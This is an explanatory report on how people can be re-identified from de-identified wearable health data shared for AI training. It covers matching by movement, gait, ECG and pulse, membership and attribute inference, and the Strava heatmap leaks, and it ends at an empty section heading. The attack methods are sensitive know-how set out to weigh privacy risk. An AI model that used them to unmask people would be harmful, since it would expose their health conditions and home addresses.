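# Privacy risks of sharing de-identified wearable health data for AI training, and whether synthetic sensor data can replace it

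## What wearables record and what de-identification removes

Watches, rings, headbands and skin patches record heartbeats, movement, sleep, sweat, brain activity and blood sugar over days, months or years. Device makers collect these wearable health data from customers, and universities collect them from volunteers. Many of these organizations reuse the data for research and for training AI models, and they usually remove names before sharing them. That may not be enough to protect people, because a long series of measurements from one person can identify them even without a name. Some researchers propose sharing synthetic data instead, which a model or simulation produces to resemble real records.

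### The signals and their levels of detail

Nearly every wearable contains an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration along three directions many times a second. Software turns its output into steps, exercise and sleep, and the raw trace also reflects the way a person walks. Most watches and rings add an optical pulse sensor, which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. The amount changes as blood fills and leaves the small vessels with each heartbeat, and from this the device works out heart rate, the time between beats and blood oxygen. (The technical name is photoplethysmography, or PPG.)

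An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A chest patch can do this for days, while a smartwatch takes a short recording when the wearer touches it with the other hand. Skin conductance sensors measure how easily a tiny current crosses the skin. Conductance rises with sweat, which can come from stress, heat or exercise. Headbands for sleep or meditation record the electroencephalogram, or EEG, the faint voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. Continuous glucose monitors, which many people with diabetes wear, estimate blood sugar every few minutes using a thin filament under the skin.

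Each of these is a sensor stream, a series of measurements over time that the data holder can store at very different levels of detail. An accelerometer that samples 20 times a second along three directions produces 5,184,000 numbers a day. A minute-by-minute series has 1,440 values a day, and a daily summary such as total steps has one.

Companies often discard the raw signal for practical reasons. Google, for example, keeps 34 values for each minute from the Fitbit Sense 2 and Pixel Watch 2 and drops the raw signals to save battery and storage (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*). This loses the exact sequence of heartbeats and any movement pattern shorter than a minute, but the 34 values still include several measures of heartbeat irregularity, the time spent in each sleep stage, and skin temperature.

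Data holders also remove detail to protect privacy. Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Inertia-1*, a comparison of AI models for motion data, that large population studies often release a single figure for the strength of movement instead of separate readings in three directions, partly to save space and partly to reduce privacy risk. If the three readings are x, y and z, the released figure is the square root of x² + y² + z², which removes the direction. However, models given all three readings outperformed models given only the combined figure.

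Coarse data still contain information about health. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained an Apple model on behavioural measures that the company derives from its devices, and combined it with an existing model of the optical pulse signal. The combination did better than the pulse model alone on most health predictions. A file of hourly activity figures is therefore also a health record, even though it doesn't show individual heartbeats.

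### One record, before and after

Suppose a fictional woman, Joan Pickett, joins a heart study and wears a watch for a year. The study's own file and the file it shares might look like this.

| | What the study holds | What the study shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Joan Pickett | removed |
| Participant code | none | P-7F3K92 |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1971 | age 53 |
| Home | street address in Duluth, Minnesota | Minnesota |
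| Watch serial number | present | removed |
| Diagnosis | atrial fibrillation | atrial fibrillation |
| First day of recording | Monday 3 June 2024 | Monday 8 January 2024 |
| Heart rate from 07:00, one value a minute | 58, 59, 63, 88, 97, 104 … | 58, 59, 63, 88, 97, 104 … |
| Steps from 07:00, one value a minute | 0, 0, 14, 96, 112, 118 … | 0, 0, 14, 96, 112, 118 … |

The right-hand column shows de-identified data. The study has removed the name and the other listed identifiers, but the record still describes one person. The heart rate and step series, which make up nearly all of the file, are exactly as the watch recorded them.

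If the study keeps a list linking P-7F3K92 to Joan Pickett, the data are also pseudonymised, because whoever holds the list can restore her name. Studies often have good reasons to keep one, such as adding next year's measurements to the right person's record. Destroying the list removes that way of identifying her, but the record is still a detailed account of a year of her life. Anonymity is a stricter test, which data meet only if no relevant party could reasonably link them to a person. American and European law define these categories differently.

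Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, published records from My Heart Counts, a Stanford University study that has collected data from iPhones and Apple Watches since 2015. Stanford's privacy office and several researchers reviewed every variable by hand. They removed the postcode but kept the state and a rounded code for how urban or rural the area is. They also reduced skin type to three levels, merged categories of race and ethnicity, and dropped four rare outcomes.

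They then moved each participant's dates by a random number of whole weeks, using the same offset for all of that person's sensor readings and questionnaires. Shifting by whole weeks preserves the day of the week, so researchers can still study weekly habits. The shift is meant to stop someone from matching a record to a dated event elsewhere, such as a hospital admission, a news report or a social media post. The release still includes the minute-level series.

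The date shift is useful, but anyone who recognises a single event can easily undo it. If a participant ran a marathon on a known date, the record shows a run of several hours, and the gap between the real date and the shifted one gives the offset for everything else. Stanford therefore also requires anyone who downloads the data to accept a contract that forbids re-identification and onward sharing, and allows training generative AI only if nobody can recover the data from the resulting model.

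### Why AI developers want the data

Much of the demand comes from foundation models, which developers train on a great deal of mostly unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. Wearable measurements are plentiful, but those with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce and expensive. A developer can work around this shortage by hiding parts of millions of recordings and training a model to fill in the gaps. The model learns ordinary and unusual patterns in the body's measurements over a day, and a small labelled set is then enough to adapt it to a condition such as high blood pressure.

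Google's current model, SensorFM, is the largest of this kind. Narayanswamy and colleagues trained it on more than one trillion minutes of sensor signals from five million people, then tested it on 35 prediction tasks in studies with 13,985 participants. They also trained smaller versions on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 people. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data and model size and was still rising at five million people, which gives developers a strong reason to want more people's data.

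Apple's behavioural model drew on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026), an overview of the field, describes most wearable datasets as much smaller and scattered across studies. Neither Apple nor Google shares the data behind these models with outside researchers. OpenMHC, which Schuetz and colleagues describe as the largest wearable health dataset that researchers can broadly obtain, holds over 67 million hours from 11,894 people, or 2 to 3 percent of Apple's hours. Half of its participants contributed about a week or less, while some contributed more than ten years. The length of a record matters for privacy as well as for research, because ten years of data contain far more that could be used to recognise a person than one week does.

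Consent also limits what Stanford can release. Its study has data from 16,993 people, who could choose to share with Stanford only or with qualified researchers worldwide. The public release includes the 11,894 who chose the second option. They agreed to share de-identified data, so what they agreed to depends on what de-identification achieves in practice.

### Three ways a record can give someone away

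A linkage attack matches a record without a name to another record that identifies the same person. If a walking app stores Joan Pickett's step counts under her name, someone who matches them to record P-7F3K92 learns from that record that she has atrial fibrillation.

Membership inference means working out whether a person's data were used to train a model or produce a synthetic dataset. If a hospital trained a model only on ECG patches from its heart-failure patients, then learning that a man's recording was in the training set reveals that he has heart failure. The attack is possible because models tend to produce slightly different outputs for recordings they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tests it on encoders, the part of a model that turns a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the most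 restricted version, the attacker submits short stretches of one person's ECG and receives a single score for each. A small classifier then predicts from the pattern of scores whether that person was in the training data. Attackers who can see the embeddings can use those directly. In either case, the attacker must already have an ECG of the person.

Attribute inference means working out an undisclosed fact about a person from data about them. An employer that receives heart rate and skin temperature from its staff's smart rings could try to estimate when a particular woman's next period is due. *FemWear* (2026) is a model built to predict period onset, cramps, other symptoms and mood for the women who use it. Its developers did not need a vast dataset of their own because they built on the OpenMHC team's public model, training only about 239,000 parameters, a tiny number by current standards.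 The gains were uneven, but those for period onset and cramps held up as positive trends under a stricter test that kept participants separate. The model outputs a probability rather than a date.

SensorFM's 35 targets show more of what a holder of the data might infer, including depression, anxiety, insulin resistance, cardiovascular disease, age and body mass index. Narayanswamy and colleagues intend these predictions for screening and for health advice to the wearer, but an insurer could use them for other purposes. A simple model given only demographic data already predicted cardiovascular disease and insulin resistance fairly well, though SensorFM's sensor-based predictions beat such models on 24 of the 30 tasks where the team compared them. Some of what SensorFM predicts could therefore be guessed from a person's age and weight, without data from a watch.

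Attribute inference also needs no re-identification when the data holder already knows whose data it has. Removing names from the research file protects Joan Pickett from a stranger who downloads it, but not from the ring company that has her account.

### Who might try, and what they would need

Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, use the term pseudo-reidentification for cases where an AI model singles out one participant in a dataset from a distinctive stretch of heart rate or glucose data. To learn that participant's name, an attacker also needs a second record of the same person that identifies them. Hallaj and colleagues therefore consider re-identification by outsiders unlikely but not negligible, and they point to leaked datasets, social media, online medical forums and data brokers as possible sources of the second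 record.

How hard it is to find a second record depends on who is looking. A company that buys data may already own activity logs from fitness apps, with email addresses attached. An insurer may collect step counts from customers in exchange for discounts, and an employer may do the same through a wellness scheme. An ex-partner may still know the password to a shared account. The data buyer wants to match thousands of records and can tolerate many errors, whereas the ex-partner is interested in one person and knows when she was ill, travelled or slept badly.

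The police can demand named records directly from a device maker. *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports* (Klosowski, 2026), a review for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that few makers publish transparency reports, where technology companies usually count such demands, so the public has little idea how often they happen.

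Matching can be simple once an attacker has a second record. Suppose the walking app gets its step counts from the same watch that Joan Pickett wore for the study. The attacker adds up the minute values in each unnamed record to get daily totals, then compares several consecutive days with the app's totals. If the totals don't match, the attacker shifts the record by a week and tries again. A random shift of up to a year in either direction would add only about a hundred tries per person, which a computer can do almost instantly. The shift therefore hardly slows an attacker who has a copy of the measurements, though it does hinder one who knows only the date she went into hospital.

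Matching two records becomes harder the more they differ. A phone in a handbag and a watch on a wrist count different numbers of steps on the same day, and an app that stores only monthly averages leaves little to compare. If the records come from different months, the attacker has to rely on a stable trait, such as a person's way of walking or the shape of their heartbeat, and judge how similar the records are. The person sought may also never have taken part in the study, in which case a search for the closest record will return a stranger's.

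## Identifying people from a week of movement: the NHANES accelerometer study

Re-identification is easy for an attacker who holds a copy of the same days' measurements. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, tested the harder case of matching people's Thursday and Friday movement data to their data from Monday to Wednesday. Their paper, *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which the US government interviews and examines a representative sample of the population and publishes the results without names.

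In the 2003–2004 and 2005–2006 rounds, participants wore an accelerometer on a belt at the right hip for seven days. The device recorded one value a minute for how intensely they moved. The team excluded 180 people with incomplete or implausible recordings, leaving 14,451.

The study's hypothetical attacker is an employer that runs a wellness scheme, so it already holds its workers' names, demographic details and activity data. A health care provider runs a weight-loss programme with activity trackers and shares the records with the employer after removing the names. If the employer can match the two files, it learns what is in its workers' health records.

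### How the matching worked

The researchers added up the minute values in 20-minute blocks, which gives 72 totals a day. They left out the weekend because people move differently then. They trained the models on the Monday to Wednesday totals, labeled with each person's record number, and tested whether the models could predict the record numbers for the Thursday and Friday totals.

Both files also contained six demographic fields: age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The American health privacy rule's list of identifiers to remove doesn't rule out sharing any of the data the team used.

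The team built a separate model for each combination of the six fields. If only one person had a given combination, that model had only one possible answer, whatever the movement data looked like. If several people shared a combination, the model could distinguish them only by how they moved.

The study tested two standard algorithms. A linear support vector machine multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and picks the person with the highest score. A random forest trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and picks the person predicted by the most trees. The table shows the percentage of people each approach matched to the right record.

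| | Adults 2003–04 | Children 2003–04 | Adults 2005–06 | Children 2005–06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 4,720 | 2,427 | 4,765 | 2,539 |
| Movement only, random forest | 5.9 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Demographics only | 81.2 | 61.6 | 80.3 | 59.6 |
| Both, support vector machine | 85.6 | 69.8 | 84.8 | 67.2 |
| Both, random forest | 94.9 | 87.4 | 93.8 | 85.5 |

The paper's summary begins with the finding that about 95 percent of adults were identified, but age, income, education and other demographic fields were enough to identify four in five without any movement data. Adding movement data to the random forest cut the number of people it failed to identify by 64 to 73 percent, depending on the group.

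Using movement data alone, about 280 of the 4,720 adults in the first round were matched, where guessing would have matched about one. This is a real but weak signal. The support vector machine did no better than guessing when it used only movement data.

Publishing less demographic detail with movement records is the simplest protection in the study, and it can considerably reduce the risk of re-identification. When the team kept only age and sex alongside the movement data, the random forest's success rate for adults in the first round fell from 94.9 to 32.0 percent. Stanford also published less demographic detail in OpenMHC by merging categories of race and ethnicity.

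### Why coarse totals still single people out

Suppose a simplified file records only whether Joan Pickett and four other people were walking or still during each of three 20-minute blocks of one Wednesday.

| | 07:00–07:20 | 08:00–08:20 | 12:20–12:40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joan | walking | walking | walking |
| Ben | walking | walking | still |
| Cara | walking | still | still |
| Dev | still | still | walking |
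| Ellen | still | still | still |

The first block alone doesn't single anyone out, because three people were walking and two were still. With the second block, Cara is the only one who walked at seven and was still at eight. With the third, all five people have different patterns.

Each extra block doubles the number of possible patterns, from 8 with three blocks to 1,024 with ten and about 16.8 million with 24. The 4,720 adults in the first NHANES round form about 11.1 million pairs. If people walked or sat still at random, 24 blocks, or eight hours, would bring the expected number of pairs with identical patterns below one. Real people's patterns are more alike than random ones because most people are asleep at three in the morning. But a block's real total can take hundreds of values instead of two, which makes matches less likely.

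A unique pattern is enough to identify someone only if the attacker has data from the same day, because people don't repeat their movements exactly from one day to the next. Suppose an unnamed Thursday record shows walking at seven, stillness at eight and walking at 12:20. Nobody in the table has that pattern, but it differs by one block from Joan's, Cara's and Dev's, so movement alone can't distinguish between the three.

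Suppose the record also gives an age of 53, and only Joan and Ellen are 53. Joan's Wednesday differs from the record in one block and Ellen's in two, so Joan is the better guess. Movement data too weak to identify someone among thousands can still be enough to tell two or three people apart, which is why it added so much once the demographic fields had shortened the list.

Making the blocks longer gives little protection when the data also includes demographics. With hourly totals and demographics, the random forest still matched 94.0 percent of adults in the first round. With daily totals and demographics it matched 87.0 percent, about six points more than with demographics alone. Daily totals without demographics matched only 0.23 percent, or 11 people, because a day's total doesn't show when someone gets up, commutes or eats lunch.

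### Other days, other weeks, other devices

The attacker in this experiment had several advantages. The two files covered the same people in the same week, and people wore the same model of accelerometer on the same hip for both. The demographic details came from a single interview, so they matched exactly. An employer's file might put someone's income in a different bracket or describe their education differently, and a method that first groups people by exact combinations of these details would then search the wrong group.

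The models in the experiment recovered record numbers, not names. Na and colleagues point out that matching a name is mathematically the same task. That is true for an employer who holds a named file of activity data, but the study didn't test how well a file from another year or another brand of device would match.

The test was also mostly closed-set, meaning that everyone the models had to identify was known to be on the list. In one variation, the team removed some people from each file so that only 60 percent of the total appeared in both. The random forest still got 90.5 percent of adults in the first round right, counting correct reports that someone had no match. The researchers expected accuracy to fall substantially if the two files had fewer people in common.

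In 2022 NHANES released more detailed recordings from its 2011–2014 rounds, with raw wrist data at 80 readings a second. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, tried to recognise people in these data by the way they walk, without using demographic fields.

The software first finds stretches of walking. For each second of walking, it compares the strength of movement at each instant with the strength 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier, and counts how often each combination occurs. This produces 432 numbers that describe the rhythm and force of a person's stride. A separate statistical model for each participant then estimates whether a given second of walking belongs to that person.

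The results depended heavily on how the team divided the data. When they drew the training and test seconds at random from the same pool of walking data, one version of the method ranked the right person in the top 1 percent of candidates 96 percent of the time. With 13,367 people, the top 1 percent is more than 130 candidates. The same version's first guess was right 34 percent of the time.

When the test seconds came from a later day, the best first-guess accuracy among 10,770 people was 5.2 percent, or about 560 people correctly identified, compared with one expected from random guessing. Na and colleagues got close to the same accuracy from movement alone, using a different sensor and much coarser data. Koffman and colleagues suggest that mood, fatigue, daily routine and the position of the device change how a person walks from one day to the next.

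The method identified people more accurately when it had more walking data. With 100 people and three minutes of walking from each, its first guess on a later day was right 28 percent of the time. With 30 minutes from each, it was right 59 percent of the time, though this fell to 27 percent when the group grew to 1,541 people. A year's recording from a watch contains far more than 30 minutes of walking.

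Only one of the team's results involves a longer gap between recordings. In an earlier dataset of 153 people, their method identified people correctly 98 percent of the time when it mixed sessions in training and testing, but only 54 percent when it trained and tested on recordings at least a week apart. The gap between a study's file and an insurer's may be months or years.

Step counts are less detailed than either of these signals, but they also contain some identifying information. *You Are How You Walk* (Surma, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used a week of step counts from 997 adults in a German city, recorded every 15 seconds by a sensor on the thigh. The researchers used a neural network to predict whether counts from two different days came from the same person.

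The best network reached an AUROC of 0.78, meaning that a true pair scores higher than a false one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It would be a poor tool for an attacker seeking one particular person among the 997, because on average about 220 strangers would look like a better match than the right record. The score may also overstate how well the network performs, since the team describes dividing the pairs of days between training and test sets but does not say that it kept each person's data in only one set.

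Separate models used the same counts to predict whether someone was over 55 and whether they were a man or a woman, each with an AUROC of 0.78. The age model relied on older people tending to walk more slowly. Education was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.65, and Surma and colleagues attribute most of that predictive performance to education's correlation with age. They say earlier work needed 259 days of daily totals to predict age and gender.

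None of these three studies followed the same people across seasons or device brands. They show that a person's movement is partly recognisable a few days later, but not how recognisable it remains after a year.

### A model that needs only step counts

Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026) nevertheless call step data "inherently privacy-preserving" in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*. In July, the paper introduced StepFM, a foundation model that uses only step counts, as an alternative to models that need raw sensor signals.

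Publishing minute-level step counts reveals less than publishing raw wrist data. These counts don't contain the shape of a stride, which the method of Koffman and colleagues needs.

But the claim that step data protect privacy by their nature goes further than that, and the paper supports it only by pointing to how little detail the data contain. The experiments measure how well the model predicts disease. StepFM takes in one value a minute for seven days, which is 20 times finer than the totals that Na and colleagues used. One of its test sets is NHANES 2005–2006, where those coarser totals, together with six demographic fields, were enough to match 94 percent of adults. (Na and colleagues used movement intensity instead of steps, so the comparison isn't exact.)

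The team trained StepFM on 141 million minutes of step data from about 14,000 people in NHANES 2011–2014, then used each participant's code to link the steps to that person's answers about diabetes, heart disease, depression and other conditions. Anyone who downloads the survey can do the same, so an attacker who recognises a participant's week of steps can also see those answers.

StepFM can also be used for attribute inference, in this case predicting health conditions from step counts. Its average AUROC across 21 conditions was 0.73, with 0.85 for diabetes and 0.83 for heart failure. Part of this may come from age, which step counts also reveal and which is correlated with both diseases. An AUROC of 0.85 is well short of a diagnosis, but an insurer could sort customers by risk without one. Customers who agreed to share only their step counts might not expect them to be used to predict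 heart disease.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on wrist recordings, and it also worked on hip recordings from the older NHANES round, Fitbit data from Switzerland and data from another brand of watch in Britain, though less accurately on some of them. The patterns associated with disease therefore carry over to other devices to some extent. These tests didn't measure whether the patterns that distinguish one person from another also carry over.

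### Pooling several people's data

Na and colleagues found that adding up each person's movement over time barely weakened their attack, so they proposed adding it up across people as well and advised combining people with largely different demographics. *A Multi-level Clustering Approach for Anonymizing Large-Scale Physical Activity Data* (2019) instead groups people with similar activity sequences. This is difficult with long sequences, because two people can differ at any moment in the day.

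Pooling makes data less useful for AI training. A model like StepFM learns from one person's week joined to that person's diagnosis, and a group average breaks that connection. Pooling also protects people only if enough of them contribute to each number. If the five people in the example pooled their steps for each 20-minute block, and four of them were asleep at three in the morning, the pooled figure for that block would be the fifth person's own step count.

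Something similar happened with a real dataset from far more people. Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, publishes a world map, without users' names, on which routes glow more brightly the more its users travel them. The version online in January 2018 combined more than one billion activities from over 10 million athletes, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava unveils stunning new global heatmap, showing more than one billion activities*.

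That month Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that American military bases were easy to pick out on the map. The reason is the same as in the pooled step counts. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) explained that the map combined millions of jogs in New York's Central Park but also showed the patrol path of a single soldier who had the app running. The crowd hid each runner in cities like New York, but there was no crowd in an empty desert. In the Yemeni city of Aden, the only noticeable activity was at a reported missile site.

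Bellingcat, which investigates using public information, also warned against reading too much into the map. One mysterious pattern in the Nevada desert turned out to be the Burning Man festival. Local reporters had already revealed most, if not all, of the supposedly secret sites, but the map added information about how people moved around them and how often.

Strava responded within weeks, first by making it easier to opt out, as Engadget's *Strava simplified how to opt out of its heat map data collection* (2018) reported. In March it limited street-level detail to registered users, and the cycling site road.cc reported that little-used places would stay off the map until several users had posted activities there. Strava also began refreshing the map every month to remove activities that users had since made private.

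*What is the half-life on a map?* (2018), an article from the defence news site C4ISRNET, noted that Strava hadn't said how many people had to use a route before it appeared on the map. It judged Strava's changes mostly cosmetic because anyone could register.

People soon found ways to identify individual users from Strava's heat map, which pooled their activity records. *You Can Run, But You Cannot Hide* (2019) describes one that used Strava's own features. An attacker picked a route from the map, uploaded a made-up recording of it, and turned the route into a "segment", a stretch on which users compete for the best time. Strava then displayed a leaderboard naming the fastest people who had used the route.

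*Heat Marks the Spot* (Childs, Nolting and Das, 2023) is the best measurement of the remaining risk, and came five years after the first scandal. The researchers looked for lines of heat that ended at someone's house. Their software took 491,463 screenshots of the map in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina, removed the roads, and found 143,799 places where activity left the road towards a home.

They then searched Strava for users by city and looked up the names in public voter records, which gave them home addresses for 11,165 people. For 31.7 percent of these people, the home was within 100 metres of one of the endpoints on the map. The figure was 37.5 percent for people with an average number of recorded activities (308). More active people were easier to find because they left more heat on the map.

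Someone who lives within 100 metres of an endpoint did not necessarily produce the heat there, so the team checked 20 matches by hand. In 17, they found a clear trace leading to the house. Of the other three, one person lived near a trail, one had a neighbour who had produced the heat, and one had a trace too faint to see. If the same proportion applied to the whole group, the true match rate would be about 27 percent, though 20 cases are too few to be sure.

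The attack also requires visiting houses in person, because it produces only a list of candidate houses in a town. Someone willing to visit 20 places could try it in 262 of the 638 cities in the study, and the team estimates that they would fail 62.5 percent of the time. This makes the attack a poor way to find thousands of people, but it could still work for a stalker looking for one person.

Strava made the attack easier by not applying users' hidden zones to the heat map, because it regarded the pooled data as de-identified. These zones hide the start and end of shared activities, which normally conceals the user's home. People who had hidden their home from followers could therefore still have a bright line leading to it on the public map.

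Strava replied that a place stays dark on the map until at least two people have recorded activities there, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap could reveal the location of your home*. Childs told NC State, his university, that the team had identified some homes anyway.

Strava's map now covers the previous twelve months instead of two years and still updates monthly, while Strava has grown to more than 150 million users, according to *A global framework to estimate urban spatial cycling patterns* (2026). *Strava Heatmaps vs Competition* (2026), from the sports technology blog the5krunner, gives the minimum as five different athletes. It also describes a map for paying subscribers that covers only the last seven days and so pools data from far fewer people.

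The protection offered by a minimum of five people depends on where Strava counts them. Five neighbours who run along the same road would meet a minimum for the area, even if only one of them uses a particular driveway. Childs and colleagues recommended a minimum for each path. They also suggested deleting all heat between a house and the street, which would barely reduce the map's usefulness for finding running routes.

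## Matching heartbeats and wrist signals to the same person

A person's walk changes from day to day, but their ECG may stay recognisable for longer because it depends more on anatomy, which changes slowly.

### Why ECGs differ between people

Every heartbeat produces the same series of waves in an ECG. A small bump called the P wave forms as the upper chambers of the heart activate. A tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex follows as the signal spreads through the lower chambers, and then a broader bump called the T wave appears as those chambers recover.

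Electrodes pick up this activity from the skin, so the body around the heart also affects the trace. *Individual identification via electrocardiogram analysis* lists the main influences as the signal's route through the heart, the heart's shape and position in the chest, and the uneven tissue the signal crosses. Two healthy women with the same heart rate can therefore have spikes of different heights, or different delays between the P wave and the spike.

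According to Hallaj and colleagues, identification by ECG dates back to 2001, when Biel and colleagues used measurements of the ECG's waves to match people's recordings to others from the same visit. In newer methods, a neural network finds the useful features. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *TransECG*, trained one on recordings of 87 people from four public datasets. They cut the recordings into eight-second stretches and each stretch into 100 pieces, and the network learned how much weight to give each piece.

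The network identified the right person 88.6 percent of the time. It placed about 54 percent of the weight on the QRS complex (the spike in the heartbeat signal), 26 percent on the interval between the spike and the T wave, and 20 percent on the interval between the P wave and the spike. The shape of the spike therefore seems to matter most, although such weights show only which parts of the signal the network emphasized.

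The evidence on how long an ECG stays recognisable is mixed. In *Biometric Recognition*, a review of ECG identification, Pereira, Conceição and colleagues (2023) describe a method that was right 92.7 percent of the time with recordings 5.5 days apart and 64.2 percent with recordings 84 days apart. The two figures come from different databases, so time may not explain the whole gap. Another method's accuracy fell from about 95 to 40 percent after a long interval, while the team behind a third found its accuracy still acceptable after 16 months.

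Accuracy also depends on where the signal is measured. In an experiment with 20 people and two sessions two weeks apart, accuracy remained highest for signals from the fingers, at 99 percent, and dropped most for signals from the chest. Smartwatch ECGs also use a finger, so they may be among the more stable signals.

Larger groups and heart disease make identification harder. Among 618 people, one system in the review picked the wrong person 15.6 percent of the time, and its errors grew with the size of the group. Another identified only 78.5 percent of patients with a common type of extra heartbeat, and heart studies recruit many such patients.

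### Linking a named ECG to a public one

Researchers have put many de-identified ECG datasets online because they think it unlikely that anyone could link the recordings to names. *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that a linkage attack could do this by comparing heartbeats, and could reveal, for example, which people in a cardiology dataset have diabetes.

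Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tested how well this might work. They pooled five public datasets that included patients with irregular heartbeats, patients with heart failure and people from the general population. Their summary gives a total of 109 people, but the datasets they list add up to 106.

The attacker in this experiment has ECGs with names attached and trains a neural network to recognise those people. For each eight-second stretch of unnamed ECG, the network estimates the probability that it came from each known person, and the attacker picks the person with the highest probability. The attacker doesn't know which of these people are in the unnamed data, so they label a stretch "unknown" if its highest probability falls below a cutoff.

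The attack was 74 percent accurate in the scenario the team calls realistic, where the attacker has ECGs from only some of the people, although the summary gives a figure of 85 percent for realistic conditions. Accuracy was 86 percent when the attacker had training data from everyone, and 72 percent when the team added artificial noise to the recordings. In the realistic scenario, precision was 97 percent, so the names the attack gave were nearly always right, but it missed about a quarter of the people it should have recognised.

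At the best cutoff, the attack wrongly matched 15.6 percent of unknown people to a known person and rejected 12.8 percent of known people as unknown. At the lowest cutoff, these errors were 40.5 and 35.8 percent. It is odd that both errors fell, because raising the cutoff on the same network can't reduce the share of known people it rejects. Something else must have changed between these tests. Elsewhere the paper gives the two errors as 12 and 18 percent.

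With an error rate of 15.6 percent, an attacker whose targets are mostly absent from the dataset would get mostly false matches. Suppose a data buyer has named ECGs from 1,000 customers, ten of whom took part in the study. At these rates the attack would recognise about nine of the ten. It would also match about 154 of the other 990 customers to strangers' records, so at best one match in 19 would be right. Those false matches come from customers who weren't in the study, so they wouldn't affect an ex-partner who already knows that Joan Pickett took part.

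The attacker's named ECGs came from the same five datasets as the unnamed ones, so the experiment never matched a watch recording to a hospital recording. The datasets also differed in equipment and in patients' illnesses. The network could have used these differences to identify a recording's dataset, narrowing the list of candidates without recognising anyone's heartbeat.

### Comparing wrist signals without training a model

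*Slice it up* (Lange, Schreieder and colleagues, 2023) tests a simpler attack that needs no training data. It uses WESAD, a public dataset that researchers often use to develop stress detectors. The 15 participants, 12 men and 3 women with an average age of 27.5, wore one device on the chest and another on the wrist while they sat through a neutral period, watched funny videos, took a standard stress test, and meditated.

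The Leipzig team used only the wrist device, which measures movement, skin temperature, skin conductance and, with an optical sensor, pulse. Each person had about 36 minutes of data. The researchers cut a short sample from each person's recording to represent the data an attacker already has, then tried to find which of the 15 remaining recordings it came from.

The attack compared signals using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one series to fit another before measuring the difference. Suppose one signal reads 60, 60, 90, 60 and another reads 60, 90, 90, 60. Compared point by point, they differ by 30 in the second position. Time warping can match the two opening 60s in the first signal to the single opening 60 in the second, and the single 90 in the first to both 90s in the second, so the distance is zero. A third signal that reads 60, 75, 60, 60 is still 15 away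 from the first after warping, because it never reaches 90. The attack then ranked the recordings by distance and picked the closest.

In the most successful version, Lange and colleagues cut every unnamed recording into overlapping slices as long as the known sample and kept the distance from the sample to the closest slice. With 16 seconds of data from all four sensors, this identified all 15 people. A weaker version compared the sample with the whole recording at once. The table gives the percentage of people identified with each sensor. Guessing would identify 6.7 percent.

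| Sensor | Whole recording | Best slice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulse | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Movement | 27.6 | 100.0 |
| Skin temperature | 8.4 | 99.6 |
| Skin conductance | 6.7 | 99.3 |
| All four | 28.9 | 100.0 |

In comparisons of whole recordings, pulse identified people best, and adding the weaker sensors made the result much worse. In comparisons of slices of recordings, every sensor identified people almost perfectly, including skin temperature, which had been little better than guessing with whole recordings.

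There are reasons to doubt that these results reflect stable differences between bodies. To speed up the comparison, the team reduced every 1,000 readings, or about 16 seconds of data, to a single number per sensor. A heartbeat lasts about a second, so the shape of the pulse wave is lost.

The team had also rescaled the signals to run from 0 to 1 before cutting out the samples. If they did this separately for each person, a pulse signal's usual level would depend on the largest spike in that session, such as one caused by a knock to the watch. The known sample would share that level with the rest of the recording but not with a sample from another day.

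The team also tested cases where some of the people they were looking for were not in the data, and accepted a match only if the distance was below a cutoff. On the real recordings, the best cutoff was zero. Measurements of the same person at two different moments rarely match exactly, so this result also suggests the method may have been picking up something about how the data were recorded or processed.

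The team also ran the attack on 10,000 artificial people generated from the same 15 recordings. It again succeeded every time, with samples of about nine minutes, and searching the whole set took two minutes on one processor core. The test shows that the method is fast, but it is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on 10,000 real people, because 15 volunteers can't supply the variety of a large population.

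Matching is easier when two devices record at the same moment, because both pick up the same heartbeats. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) uses this to let one device confirm who is wearing another. In tests with 33 people wearing bands, glasses, rings or earphones, it told genuine pairs of pulse signals from false ones with 95.5 percent balanced accuracy, a measure that weights both kinds of pair equally. A company holding pulse data from one device could in principle use the same method to find the wearer's data from another, if both datasets kept the signal in enough detail.

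### Hiding identity while keeping the diagnosis

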